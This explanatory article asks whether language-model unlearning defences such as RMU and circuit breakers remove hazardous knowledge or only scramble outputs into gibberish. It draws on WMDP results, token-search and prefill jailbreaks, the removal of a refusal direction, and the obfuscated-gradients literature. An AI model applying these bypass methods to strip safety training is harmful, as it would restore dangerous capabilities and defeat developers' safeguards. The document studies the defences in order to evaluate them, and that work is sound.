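# Is a language model that answers dangerous questions with gibberish safe, or is its knowledge only hidden?

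## What does it mean for a model to answer a dangerous question with gibberish?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes the text so far, such as a user's question, and computes how likely each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

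A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which number in the billions in a typical model and store whatever the model has learned. After training, they stay fixed. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, and they are discarded when the text ends. Each layer of the model uses its own weights to transform the activations from the layer below, then passes the result up. The top layer's output becomes a score for each possible next token.

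Training spreads each fact over many of a model's weights, as Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, and the same weights also serve unrelated facts. Removing one fact therefore tends to damage others. Because nobody can look up a fact in the weights, anyone checking whether a model knows something has to infer it from what the model writes or from what happens inside the model as it writes.

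Models that train on a large share of the public internet pick up material that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A scrambling defence goes further by training the model so that its activations become useless for continuing a text on a dangerous topic but stay much the same on everything else. The best-known examples are RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) and circuit breakers. A model with such a defence answers a question about baking bread normally but responds to a question about enhancing a virus with nonsense. The nonsense doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the knowledge.

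### Three replies to a dangerous question

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They asked two versions of Yi-34B, an openly available chat model, the same question about attacking a web browser. The original version replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." The RMU version produced strings like "., AA:, How, A, A: A on" while under attack by a search algorithm, which kept revising twenty tokens added to the question to force an answer. Under this attack, the original model answered in fewer than 50 steps, while the RMU version was still writing nonsense after 2,500.

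So the original model had the knowledge when it refused to answer. But a model that had never seen the material could refuse in the same words, because refusing only requires recognizing the topic. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reply on questions about hazardous biology. A model fine-tuned (trained further on a small amount of data) to answer "I don't know" often did so, but still picked the right option at a high rate when the questions were multiple choice. When they gave similar training to a model that had already undergone RMU, it declined 63% of the questions at first, but only 26% both at first and after a follow-up.

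A fluent wrong answer looks more like real ignorance than gibberish does, but even ordinary models with no defence give wrong answers about facts they have stored. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts in its test, yet fail to recall 26–34% of them when they answer directly. Gu and colleagues show an RMU model inventing a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. That model may still have the facts about the drug.

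*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures hidden knowledge by pairing each right answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and counting the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output, or from a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The paper counts a model as having hidden knowledge if the classifier ranks answers better than any output-based score does. Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, the average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. These results make it hard to conclude from a wrong answer that a model doesn't know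 the right one, but they don't mean that a user could extract all those facts, because recognising a right answer is easier than producing it.

That leaves incoherent text, which has at least two different causes. One is damage to the whole model, which can result from gradient ascent, an older unlearning technique that runs training in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers every question with "always always always" after gradient ascent, even questions about real authors and world facts that it was supposed to remember. The other cause is a targeted disturbance, as in a scrambling defence, where the model still writes well about everything else.

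Neither cause settles whether the knowledge is gone. A network with random, untrained weights produces gibberish and contains no knowledge. However, Li and colleagues report that a model treated with LLMU, one of the older methods they compared with RMU, scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible grade on this test of conversational quality. The model still retained nearly all the knowledge measured by a multiple-choice exam in hazardous biology, scoring 59.5%, compared with 63.7% before treatment and 25% for guessing.

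### Removed, buried, or one small change away

A model that answers dangerous questions with gibberish could be in any of three conditions. The dangerous knowledge may have been removed, meaning that nobody can recover it from the weights without teaching it to the model again. It may still be in the weights but hard to reach, so that recovering it takes a long training run, a lot of data or considerable skill. Or it may be intact and easy to reach, so that a short fine-tuning run or a small edit to the activations brings the answers back. In the last two cases the model has hidden knowledge, which is knowledge still stored in the weights that the model does not show under a given test.

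A user typing questions cannot tell whether the knowledge is behind a thin barrier, behind a thick one, or removed. A thick barrier takes more work to get past than a thin one, but that work shrinks as tools improve and people publish what worked. If the knowledge has been removed, a person who wants the capability back has to supply the knowledge from somewhere else. Li and colleagues were unsure which of these RMU achieves. They write that because it changes the weights in only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

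### Knowing facts and carrying out a task

"Capability" can also mean more than knowing facts. Building a weapon takes a long sequence of steps, with troubleshooting in between, and a model may know many relevant facts without being able to combine them. There are also physical obstacles, such as obtaining equipment and materials. Li and colleagues respond that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken these obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them.

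A model may also stop answering particular questions but keep the general ability it learned from them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, imagine a model that learned from a collection of worked solutions to math problems and must then forget them. Stopping the model from answering those problems is easy, but if it learned a general way of reasoning from them, it will still solve similar ones. They call this a derived capability. For dangerous topics, the worry would be that a model loses a list of facts but can still work some of them out.

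### WMDP and MMLU

Most experiments on scrambling defences test for dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). The published version has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. The Center for AI Safety's launch notice, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives the total as 4,157. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

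A public exam on how to build weapons would itself be dangerous, so the questions are proxies. They ask about things that come before the truly sensitive knowledge, are closely related to it or form part of it. The hope is that a model without the proxy knowledge also lacks the rest. To check this, Li and colleagues privately tested a small open chat model, Zephyr-7B, on 122 biology questions they had set aside during the writing as too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is decent support for the proxies, though from only one model and one subject, and it doesn't show whether RMU removed either kind of knowledge or hid both.

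Each question has four options, and the scoring program counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next token as its choice. The model doesn't have to write out an answer, so it gets a score even if it can no longer write a sentence. Random guessing would score 25% on average. A score near 25% shows that the model's ranking of the four letters, at the end of one particular prompt, carries almost no information about the right answer. This could happen because the model lacks the knowledge, or because something garbles the signal on its way to the last layer.

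Multiple-choice answers can mislead in other ways too. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", and found that models treated with gradient-ascent methods chose it very often. The models kept choosing it after the researchers replaced its wording with a remark about the weather in California. The models had learned to pick the last letter, and when the researchers shuffled the option's position, the rate fell to about 20%, which is chance among five options.

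Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge that would help with malicious use. They also write that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon. The second claim has held up better than the first, which assumes that testing reveals all of a model's knowledge.

WMDP should be paired with a test of general ability, since the easiest way to lower a model's WMDP score is to break the model. The usual choice is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a four-choice exam on dozens of school and university subjects. A good defence should lower WMDP accuracy towards 25% and leave MMLU accuracy unchanged. RMU comes close on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology part of WMDP and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the computer security part, while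 MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, RMU also caused much larger losses on MMLU subjects related to the dangerous topics. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions, which are ordinary textbook material, and from 65% to 45% on its computer security questions.

### What an adversary can touch

How much protection gibberish gives depends on what the person asking can do. Some people can only send prompts through a chat window or programming interface and read the output, perhaps with some of the token probabilities. They can do little more than reword the question or add strings of tokens, as in the attack on Yi-34B.

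Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through a service. Customers upload examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customers use the copy without seeing its weights. The company can inspect the examples, and Li and colleagues point out that it can also apply unlearning after fine-tuning the copy and before the customer uses it.

A model is hardest to defend when attackers have its weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, read and edit its activations, or alter single weights, with no time limit or monitoring. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private, and they state that they do not address the threat of someone retraining a model on the forgotten material once its weights are public. Security researchers often speak of black-box, grey-box and white-box adversaries instead. Black-box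 and white-box correspond to text-only access and full possession of the weights, but the grey-box adversary in the survey by Shankar and colleagues knows the model's design or which unlearning method its developer used, which is different from having access to a fine-tuning service.

### What researchers in 2026 mean by "unlearning"

In common use, "unlearning" means any change that makes a trained model lose chosen knowledge or stop showing it. Whether both should count has become contentious. Shankar and colleagues divide unlearning into three levels. With behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the unwanted answers under standard prompts. With representation-level attenuation, the knowledge is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable. True forgetting leaves a model equivalent to one that never trained on the material. They think suppression is adequate for stopping a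 model from reciting copyrighted text. For hazardous knowledge, they set true forgetting as the minimum but find no method that reliably achieves it. A broader survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), reaches the compatible conclusion that "stronger suppression alone need not imply better removal".

Yoon and colleagues argue that most work called "machine unlearning" should go by another name. They would reserve the term for making a model indistinguishable, at least approximately, from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. They would use separate names for suppressing particular outputs, obfuscating internal representations, editing facts, training the model to refuse, and filtering while the model runs. They class RMU as obfuscation. They also argue that WMDP measures whether a capability has been suppressed, and that a low score doesn't show whether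 the model is equivalent to a retrained one.

Their complaint about the evidence is sound. A benchmark that counts failure to answer as forgetting gives the best scores to whatever blocks answers most thoroughly. A model that refuses every question can therefore outscore one that never saw the data, since the latter would still get some answers partly right. But their definition is incomplete as a standard for safety, because it permits any capability that the retrained model would also have. A model could meet it perfectly and still work out something dangerous from the data that remained.

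The 2026 papers also disagree about what gibberish indicates. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods into those that delete knowledge by changing the weights and those that leave it intact but steer the model to a refusal, and it lists gibberish among the side effects of deletion. It also proposes a gauge of whether knowledge is present, calculated from the scores the model gives to all possible next tokens. Confident scores count as a sign that the model has an answer, and near-random ones as a sign that it lacks one. This is a reasonable guess for a model that nobody has tampered with. But a scrambling defence aims to produce near-random output whatever the weights contain, so the gauge could wrongly indicate that the knowledge is absent. Gu and colleagues make a similar leap when they take RMU's low WMDP score as proof that it "successfully erased the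 target knowledge". Yoon and colleagues examine the same method and see internal confusion but no evidence of erasure.

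## How do scrambling defences work, and why does the output turn to gibberish?

RMU gives a finished model a short extra round of training on two collections of text, a forget set that covers the dangerous field and a retain set of ordinary writing. The training scrambles the model's activations on the forget set and keeps them nearly unchanged on the retain set, without anyone locating the weights that store a dangerous fact.

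Li and colleagues made their biology forget set from the research papers behind the WMDP biology questions. For computer security, they collected passages from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and kept those that another language model rated 9 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, for offensive hacking content. They didn't train on the WMDP questions themselves because they wanted a method that could cover a whole field from a limited sample. They left out chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

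The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, because the model could relearn the forgotten material from similar texts. So nothing in the training specifically protected textbook virology, which helps explain why accuracy on it collapsed too.

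### How RMU changes the activations

The developer first chooses a layer of the model and a target for its activations. A token's activation at a layer is a list of numbers (4,096 in Zephyr-7B), which you can picture as an arrow with a direction and a length. To make the target, the developer fills a list of the same size with random numbers between 0 and 1, rescales it to length 1 to get the random unit vector u, and multiplies u by a number c. The target, c·u, stays the same for every text and training step.

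At each step, the developer runs some forget texts and some retain texts through the model and computes two losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. Write h for an activation in the model under training, and h₀ for the activation the original model computes at the same point in the same text. Then:

Forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget texts

Retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain texts

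Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars stand for length, so each loss is a squared distance. The number α sets how heavily drift on ordinary text counts. Training lowers the total by adjusting only the feed-forward blocks in the chosen layer and the two below it. Li and colleagues regard feed-forward blocks as the part that encodes knowledge.

For Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, they used layer 7, with c at 6.5 and α at 1,200. For Yi-34B they used layer 15, with c at 300 and α at 350. Each run took at most 500 steps. On Yi-34B, the activations on dangerous text became very large after about 200 steps. On harmless biology and computing texts they stayed about the same size as in the original model, even though those texts were not in the retain set.

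As a toy example of how the losses work, suppose an activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). Two texts from the forget set start with activations of (2, −1) and (−1, 2), at squared distances of 97 and 85 from the target. After training, their activations are (5.9, 8.1) and (6.1, 7.9), each at a squared distance of 0.02. The activation on a retain text has drifted from (1, 3) to (1.1, 2.9), also a squared distance of 0.02. With α at 1,200, this drift adds 24 to the total loss, so further training would act almost entirely to undo it.

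The two forget texts began 4.2 apart and ended 0.28 apart. The layers above now receive almost the same input for both, so they can hardly respond differently to them. But a small difference remains, and the upper layers' weights are unchanged. Neither loss measures whether a fact remains in the weights, so training can reach a low total loss either by erasing the facts about viruses or by keeping them all and filling the layer with noise whenever viruses come up.

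### CUT, RMU and the scores in each version

The first release of the WMDP paper described a different target and called the method CUT, for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. Li and colleagues ran the original model on two prompts, "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a dangerous topic, and subtracted the expert activation from the novice one. They then trained the model to shift its activations on forget texts by c times this difference, intending to give it a novice's grasp of the subject.

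Further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered. CUT worked because it made the activations longer, so the researchers replaced the novice vectors with random ones of the same length, got the same performance and renamed the method RMU. This weakens the original account of the training, because a low test score that random vectors can also produce is no sign that the model has come to resemble someone who never learned the subject.

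The current version of the paper reports scores for RMU, which differ a little from the first release's scores for CUT. Each cell below gives the score before and after training. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages, and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

| Model | Version and method | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | First release, CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 7.33 → 7.20 |
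| Zephyr-7B | Current, RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | First release, CUT | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 7.65 → 7.11 |
| Yi-34B | Current, RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Current, RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The starting scores also differ between versions, probably because the published set of questions shrank. RMU left Zephyr-7B's chemistry score unchanged at 45.8%, as expected for a field outside the forget set.

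Li and colleagues made strong claims about what these scores meant. In the first release, after a linear probe failed to read the answers from the model's activations, they wrote that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". In the current version, they write that "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the knowledge" that malicious users need and, in the conclusion, that RMU "removes hazardous knowledge". Their admission that RMU may obfuscate knowledge more than unlearn it fits the method better, since the training loss has no term for removing knowledge.

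### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers appeared in 2024, a few months after RMU. Their developers wanted to interrupt harmful answers on any subject. Like RMU, the training procedure, called representation rerouting, uses two sets of text and a frozen copy of the original model, but the texts and losses differ.

The developers used a language model without safety training to write the harmful set, which consisted of short harmful requests and answers covering many kinds of harm. They removed examples that closely resembled those in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests they planned to use for testing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the two models they trained, already refused most such requests, so they added examples that bypass refusal. The retain set for this model mixed ordinary conversations with refusals to preserve its ability to refuse.

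The rerouting loss compares directions. The cosine of the angle between two activations is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With h and h₀ as before:

Rerouting loss = cos(h, h₀), or 0 if the cosine is negative

Retain loss = ‖h − h₀‖

Suppose the original model's activation at some point in a harmful answer is (2, −1). At the start of training, the new model's activation is identical, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training turns the activation to (1, 2), it is at right angles to the original and the loss is 0. Turning it further, to (−2, 1), would bring the cosine to −1, but the cut-off would keep the loss at 0, so the loss doesn't push the activation past a right angle. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vast number of directions are at right angles to the original, and any of them gives a loss of 0. RMU, by contrast,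 moves the activations for all dangerous texts to the same place.

Training first breaks the harmful activations and then increasingly repairs ordinary ones, because the balance between the losses changes. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight α·t/2T. For Llama-3-8B, α is 10, so the weights start near 10 and 0 and both end at 5. The developers applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained small add-on sets of weights in the first 21 layers. The run took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

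Training with RMU's loss on the same data failed to converge on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, it blocked more attacks than rerouting, with 2.8% succeeding against 7.0%, but the MT-Bench grade was lower, at 7.1 against 7.5. The main advantages of rerouting's cosine loss are therefore that it is stable and does less damage to conversation.

The main HarmBench results below show the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with before and after training, as judged by a separate classifier.

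| What the tester could change | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, plain requests only | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| The wording, using prompts that people had written | 77.4 → 6.8 | 8.3 → 0.0 |
| The wording, refined by another model | 85.8 → 17.5 | 17.4 → 2.1 |
| Added tokens, chosen by a search algorithm | 88.7 → 11.2 | 44.5 → 2.5 |
| The numbers that encode the input | 92.1 → 15.7 | 80.4 → 9.6 |

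The models' general ability barely changed. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 59.1% to 58.9% for Mistral-7B and from 65.6% to 65.0% for Llama-3-8B. Of 500 harmless requests from real users, the share that went unanswered rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B.

The developers concluded that circuit breakers make models intrinsically safer and robust to attacks they were not trained against. This claim is about the models' ability to produce harmful output, which the table measures. The table doesn't show whether the weights still contain the dangerous knowledge, because the classifier counts gibberish as a success for the defence either way.

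RMU's forget set consists of documents about a field, so the training affects a student's question about viruses as well as an attacker's. Li and colleagues also tried RMU on harmless subjects, with similar results. When they made Zephyr-7B forget law, its accuracy on MMLU's law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but its accuracy on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. RMU was more selective for economics, where accuracy fell from 60.2% to 27.3% but accuracy on the related subject of econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

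Circuit breakers target harmful acts, whether or not those acts require specialist knowledge. The harmful set can include threatening messages and fraudulent emails, while a factual answer about viruses should pass if it doesn't resemble the harmful examples. Circuit breakers therefore interfere less with legitimate use, but they are also less suited to removing knowledge, because the trained model can still use the same facts in a harmless answer. Their protection also depends on the training examples. When the developers trained separate versions on single categories of harm, each version was most robust in its own category, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime did.

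### Why the output turns to nonsense

The layers above the scrambled one learned, during the model's original training, to work with meaningful activations. After RMU they receive something close to c·u. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, work out what should happen next. They assume that RMU has succeeded, so that the activation for every token of a dangerous text is c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error. Let g stand for everything the upper layers do, and W for the final step that turns activations into a score for each possible next token. To a good approximation,

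scores ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

where J measures how much the output of the upper layers changes when their input changes slightly. The first term is the same for every dangerous question, because u and c were fixed before training began. It amounts to a default ranking of the vocabulary that has nothing to do with what the user asked. The second term is noise. The model still has to pick a token at each step, and it picks from a ranking that carries no information about the question. Repetition is a natural result. Under attack, the RMU version of Yi-34B answered a question about influenza with line after line of "A More".

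Dang and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with the 3,260 biology and computer security questions in WMDP. They let the model write 30 tokens in response to each question and recorded the highest score for each token. In the original model, the highest scores varied widely. After RMU, the scores were lower overall and clustered in a narrow bell curve, which the researchers interpreted as low confidence.

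The measurement agrees with the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A model computes probabilities from the differences between scores, so the probabilities wouldn't change if every score fell by the same amount. Measuring how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary would have tested the theory more directly.

The derivation also assumes that the leftover error ε is random. In the toy example, the two forget texts ended on either side of the target, at (5.9, 8.1) and (6.1, 7.9), and the small gap between them was enough to tell them apart. If the error depends on the text in a consistent way, the scrambled layer still carries information about the question, and someone who can amplify that information may be able to use it. The theory explains why ordinary output is nonsense, but it doesn't settle whether anything useful remains in the model.

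Dang and colleagues use the same assumption to explain why RMU resists attacks that search for helpful tokens, such as the 2,500-step attempt on Yi-34B. These attacks calculate how the chance of a harmful answer would change if one token replaced another. If the activation at the scrambled layer is nearly c·u whatever the tokens are, the calculated change is close to zero for every replacement, so it gives no guide to which tokens would help. Dang and colleagues also say that RMU models "erase undesirable knowledge". But their explanation requires only that the path between the question and the upper layers is blocked, so it applies equally well to a model that still has the knowledge.

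The length of the target, c, matters too. Dang and colleagues found that a larger c brought activations on dangerous text closer to the direction of u and lowered accuracy further on WMDP, but also on MMLU. With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked on Zephyr-7B when applied at any layer from 3 to 10, and worked poorly from layer 11 upwards. Activations in the later layers are already longer than 6.5, and training failed to move them to the target.

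Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a multiple, usually five, of the original activation's length. Applied at layer 7, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on computer security, compared with 28.8% on both in their own run of ordinary RMU. MMLU accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 56.8% for ordinary RMU. A score of 23.7% is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so it can't mean that the model knows less than one that scores 25%.

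### How a dangerous term sets off the noise

A language model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it. The first word of a virology paper could also be the first word of a Wikipedia article, so training cannot scramble its activations in the paper while preserving them in the article. The noise can start only once the subject is clear from the text. From then on, the forget loss applies to every token, so a model that satisfies it has to keep scrambling activations even on harmless words like "the" and "of".

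A dangerous term can therefore trigger the scrambling. Later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so the disturbance carries forward. Once the model starts writing gibberish, it also has to continue from that gibberish. This follows from how RMU's loss and language models work, but it would take experiments to determine how long the noise lasts after a single term and whether returning to a safe subject ends it.

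The developers of circuit breakers observed the switch in their own models. In one test, they began the model's answer for it with the opening words of instructions for making an illegal drug, then compared the activations of the circuit-broken Llama-3-8B with those of the original model. The two sets diverged sharply from layer 10 upwards before the model had written a word of its own. In a similar test on Mistral-7B, with the drug's name slightly disguised, the activations diverged only after the model had begun to write. The developers say that models under attack commonly start on a harmful answer and lapse into meaningless text before revealing anything dangerous.

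In many cases, the activations also became much longer at the break, though the rerouting loss constrains only their direction. A change this large is easy to detect. The developers suggest that a company using circuit breakers could monitor for it, stop the output and show the user an ordinary refusal instead of gibberish.

### When the target vector is not random

CUT's novice vectors made no difference to the WMDP score, but the choice of vector can change much else. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random vector with meaningful ones. They start from the hypothesis that a model represents many high-level ideas, such as positive sentiment or refusal, as directions in its activations. One can estimate such a direction by comparing activations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as harmful and harmless instructions. Their training either adds the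 vector to the activations on the forget set (still hazardous biology and computer security) or removes the part of those activations that lies along it.

Before training, Llama-3-8B refused 3.8% of a set of harmless instructions. After training that added a refusal vector, it refused all of them. When the training added a random vector instead, it refused 4.8%. Yet the two trained models scored almost the same on the standard tests, with 31.8% and 34.0% on WMDP, down from 58.7%, and 62.5% and 62.7% on MMLU. A developer who looked only at those scores could not tell which model refused the harmless instructions.

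Removing the refusal direction had the opposite effect. Llama-3-8B then refused only 1.9% of harmful instructions, down from 98.1%. Its WMDP score also fell, to 38.4%, so the model appears safer than the original by the usual measure of hazardous knowledge, even though it has lost nearly all of its refusals. Its MMLU accuracy dropped from 63.8% to 55.1%, which might have prompted someone to look more closely.

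Some vectors improved performance on an unrelated task. When prompted with the name of a country followed by an empty label, with no instruction to name the capital, the original Mistral-7B gave the capital 11.9% of the time. After training with a vector that represents the task of naming capitals, it did so 70.4% of the time, and its WMDP score fell from 55.7% to 26.6%. When Zephyr-7B received a vector for giving antonyms, its accuracy on capitals fell from 24.6% to 8.4%, although the paper reports that unrelated tasks were unaffected.

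Gains on harder tasks came with greater drawbacks. A vector derived from prompts with five worked examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 10.1% to 47.2% without examples in the prompt. The original model reached 81.8% with the examples. MMLU accuracy fell from 71.8% to 58.7%, and the WMDP score fell only as far as 41.6%, from 64.4%.

Training with a random vector can also have side effects. When the researchers asked Mistral-7B to classify positive sentences from film reviews, the original model always replied with "positive" or "negative". After training with a random vector, 93.2% of its replies were neither. Zephyr-7B did not have this problem, so the damage varies by model.

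A random vector also has to stay the same throughout training. With a fixed vector, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new one at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, and the activations on dangerous text kept almost their original direction. *Beyond Forgetting* attributes this to the changing targets, which pull in conflicting directions so that the updates cancel out. The developers of circuit breakers found that new random vectors at each step could work if all their entries were positive, but failed if the entries were centred on zero. This fits the explanation, because positive vectors have a definite average direction while centred ones average to zero.

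Dang and colleagues also tried adding their vectors to the activations while the model ran, without any training. This changed the model's behaviour in the intended direction, but it either didn't change WMDP and MMLU scores or lowered both together. With training, the method lowered WMDP scores more than MMLU scores. Plausibly, the model learns to recognise a dangerous topic and disturb its own activations when one appears, which it could do with its knowledge of the topic intact. The researchers don't claim to have erased anything, and acknowledge that their methods "may fall into the category of *superficial masking*".

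## Does a failed attack show that the defence works?

Researchers who study image classifiers faced this question years before anyone tried to make a language model forget. An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat", to a picture. It may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences, and they usually test one by attacking the defended classifier and reporting how often the attack fails.

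### How a gradient guides an attack

A picture has thousands of pixels, so random changes would rarely fool the classifier. Most attacks instead use the gradient, a list with one number per pixel that gives how fast the classifier's score for the right label would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever lowers the score, then computes the gradient for the new picture and repeats, keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

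Suppose a toy classifier's input is a single pixel with brightness x, between 0 and 1. Its score is 2 − 100 × (x − 0.50), and it gives the right label whenever the score is above zero. The original picture has x = 0.50, so it scores 2. The gradient is −100, so the attacker can lower the score by making the pixel brighter. If the rules allow a change of up to 0.03, the attacker can reach x = 0.53, where the score is −1 and the label is wrong.

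A defence could round x to two decimal places before passing it to the classifier. Changing x from 0.500 to 0.501 then makes no difference to the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell whether to raise or lower x. An attack that follows the gradient stays at 0.50 and fails. But rounding leaves 0.53 unchanged, so the classifier still gets it wrong. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, and the attack works again.

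*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect and described three forms of it. One is shattered gradients, where the gradient doesn't exist or is wrong. Rounding or numerical errors can cause this. The remedy is to run the defence as usual when computing the score, but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

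Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness, for example by resizing each picture by a random amount. The gradient differs from run to run, so an attack based on one run may fail on the next. Averaging the gradient over many runs gives the attacker a useful direction.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence passes the picture through a long chain of computations, because the gradient is a product with one factor for each step. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to less than a quadrillionth, and fifty factors of 2 to more than a quadrillion. An attacker can't use a gradient that small or that large, but can sometimes search over a different set of variables that the chain leaves unchanged.

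### Nine defences at one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed without mathematical proof that they could withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Staying within the limits each defence's developers had set, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

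The last column below gives the share of pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly under attack. The rows are not comparable because the tests used different sets of pictures and different limits.

| Defence | How it works | Gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress the picture or rebuild it from pieces | Shattered | 0% |
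| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects altered pictures by their distance from their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Sets randomly chosen activations to zero | Stochastic | 0% |
| Randomisation layer | Resizes and pads the picture at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a similar, more typical one | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with the closest one a generator can make | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
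| Adversarial training | Trains the classifier on attacked pictures | Not obfuscated | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks made against an earlier classifier | Not obfuscated | 15% |

The original tests used attacks that were too weak to break the defences. Stochastic activation pruning was tested with a single gradient step, computed from one random run. The randomisation layer's developers had considered an attack that covered many more random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The strongest attack they tried left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and reduced it to zero.

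A failed attack can also make the worse of two defences look better. A classifier that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training was 80% accurate under its developers' own attack, but only 30% accurate under the new attack. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50% under the new attack, so adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool. This happened because the developers had trained it against an attack that was too weak.

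### Five warning signs and a defence that showed none of them

Athalye and colleagues list five results which suggest that an attack failed for lack of direction:

- Attacks that take one step succeed more often than attacks that take many. Extra steps should help, so the longer attack has probably got stuck.
- Attackers who can't look inside the classifier do better than attackers who can. Full access should never be a disadvantage.
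- An attack with no limit on how far it can change the picture still fails some of the time. Without a limit, it should always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where an attack using the gradient finds none.
- A looser limit on the changes doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign in the paper that introduced it. Adversarial examples made for a different classifier cut its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%.

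The list came with a warning that it might miss some cases, but later developers treated it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample called parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network in amounts that the network learns during training. This defence showed none of the five signs in its developers' tests.

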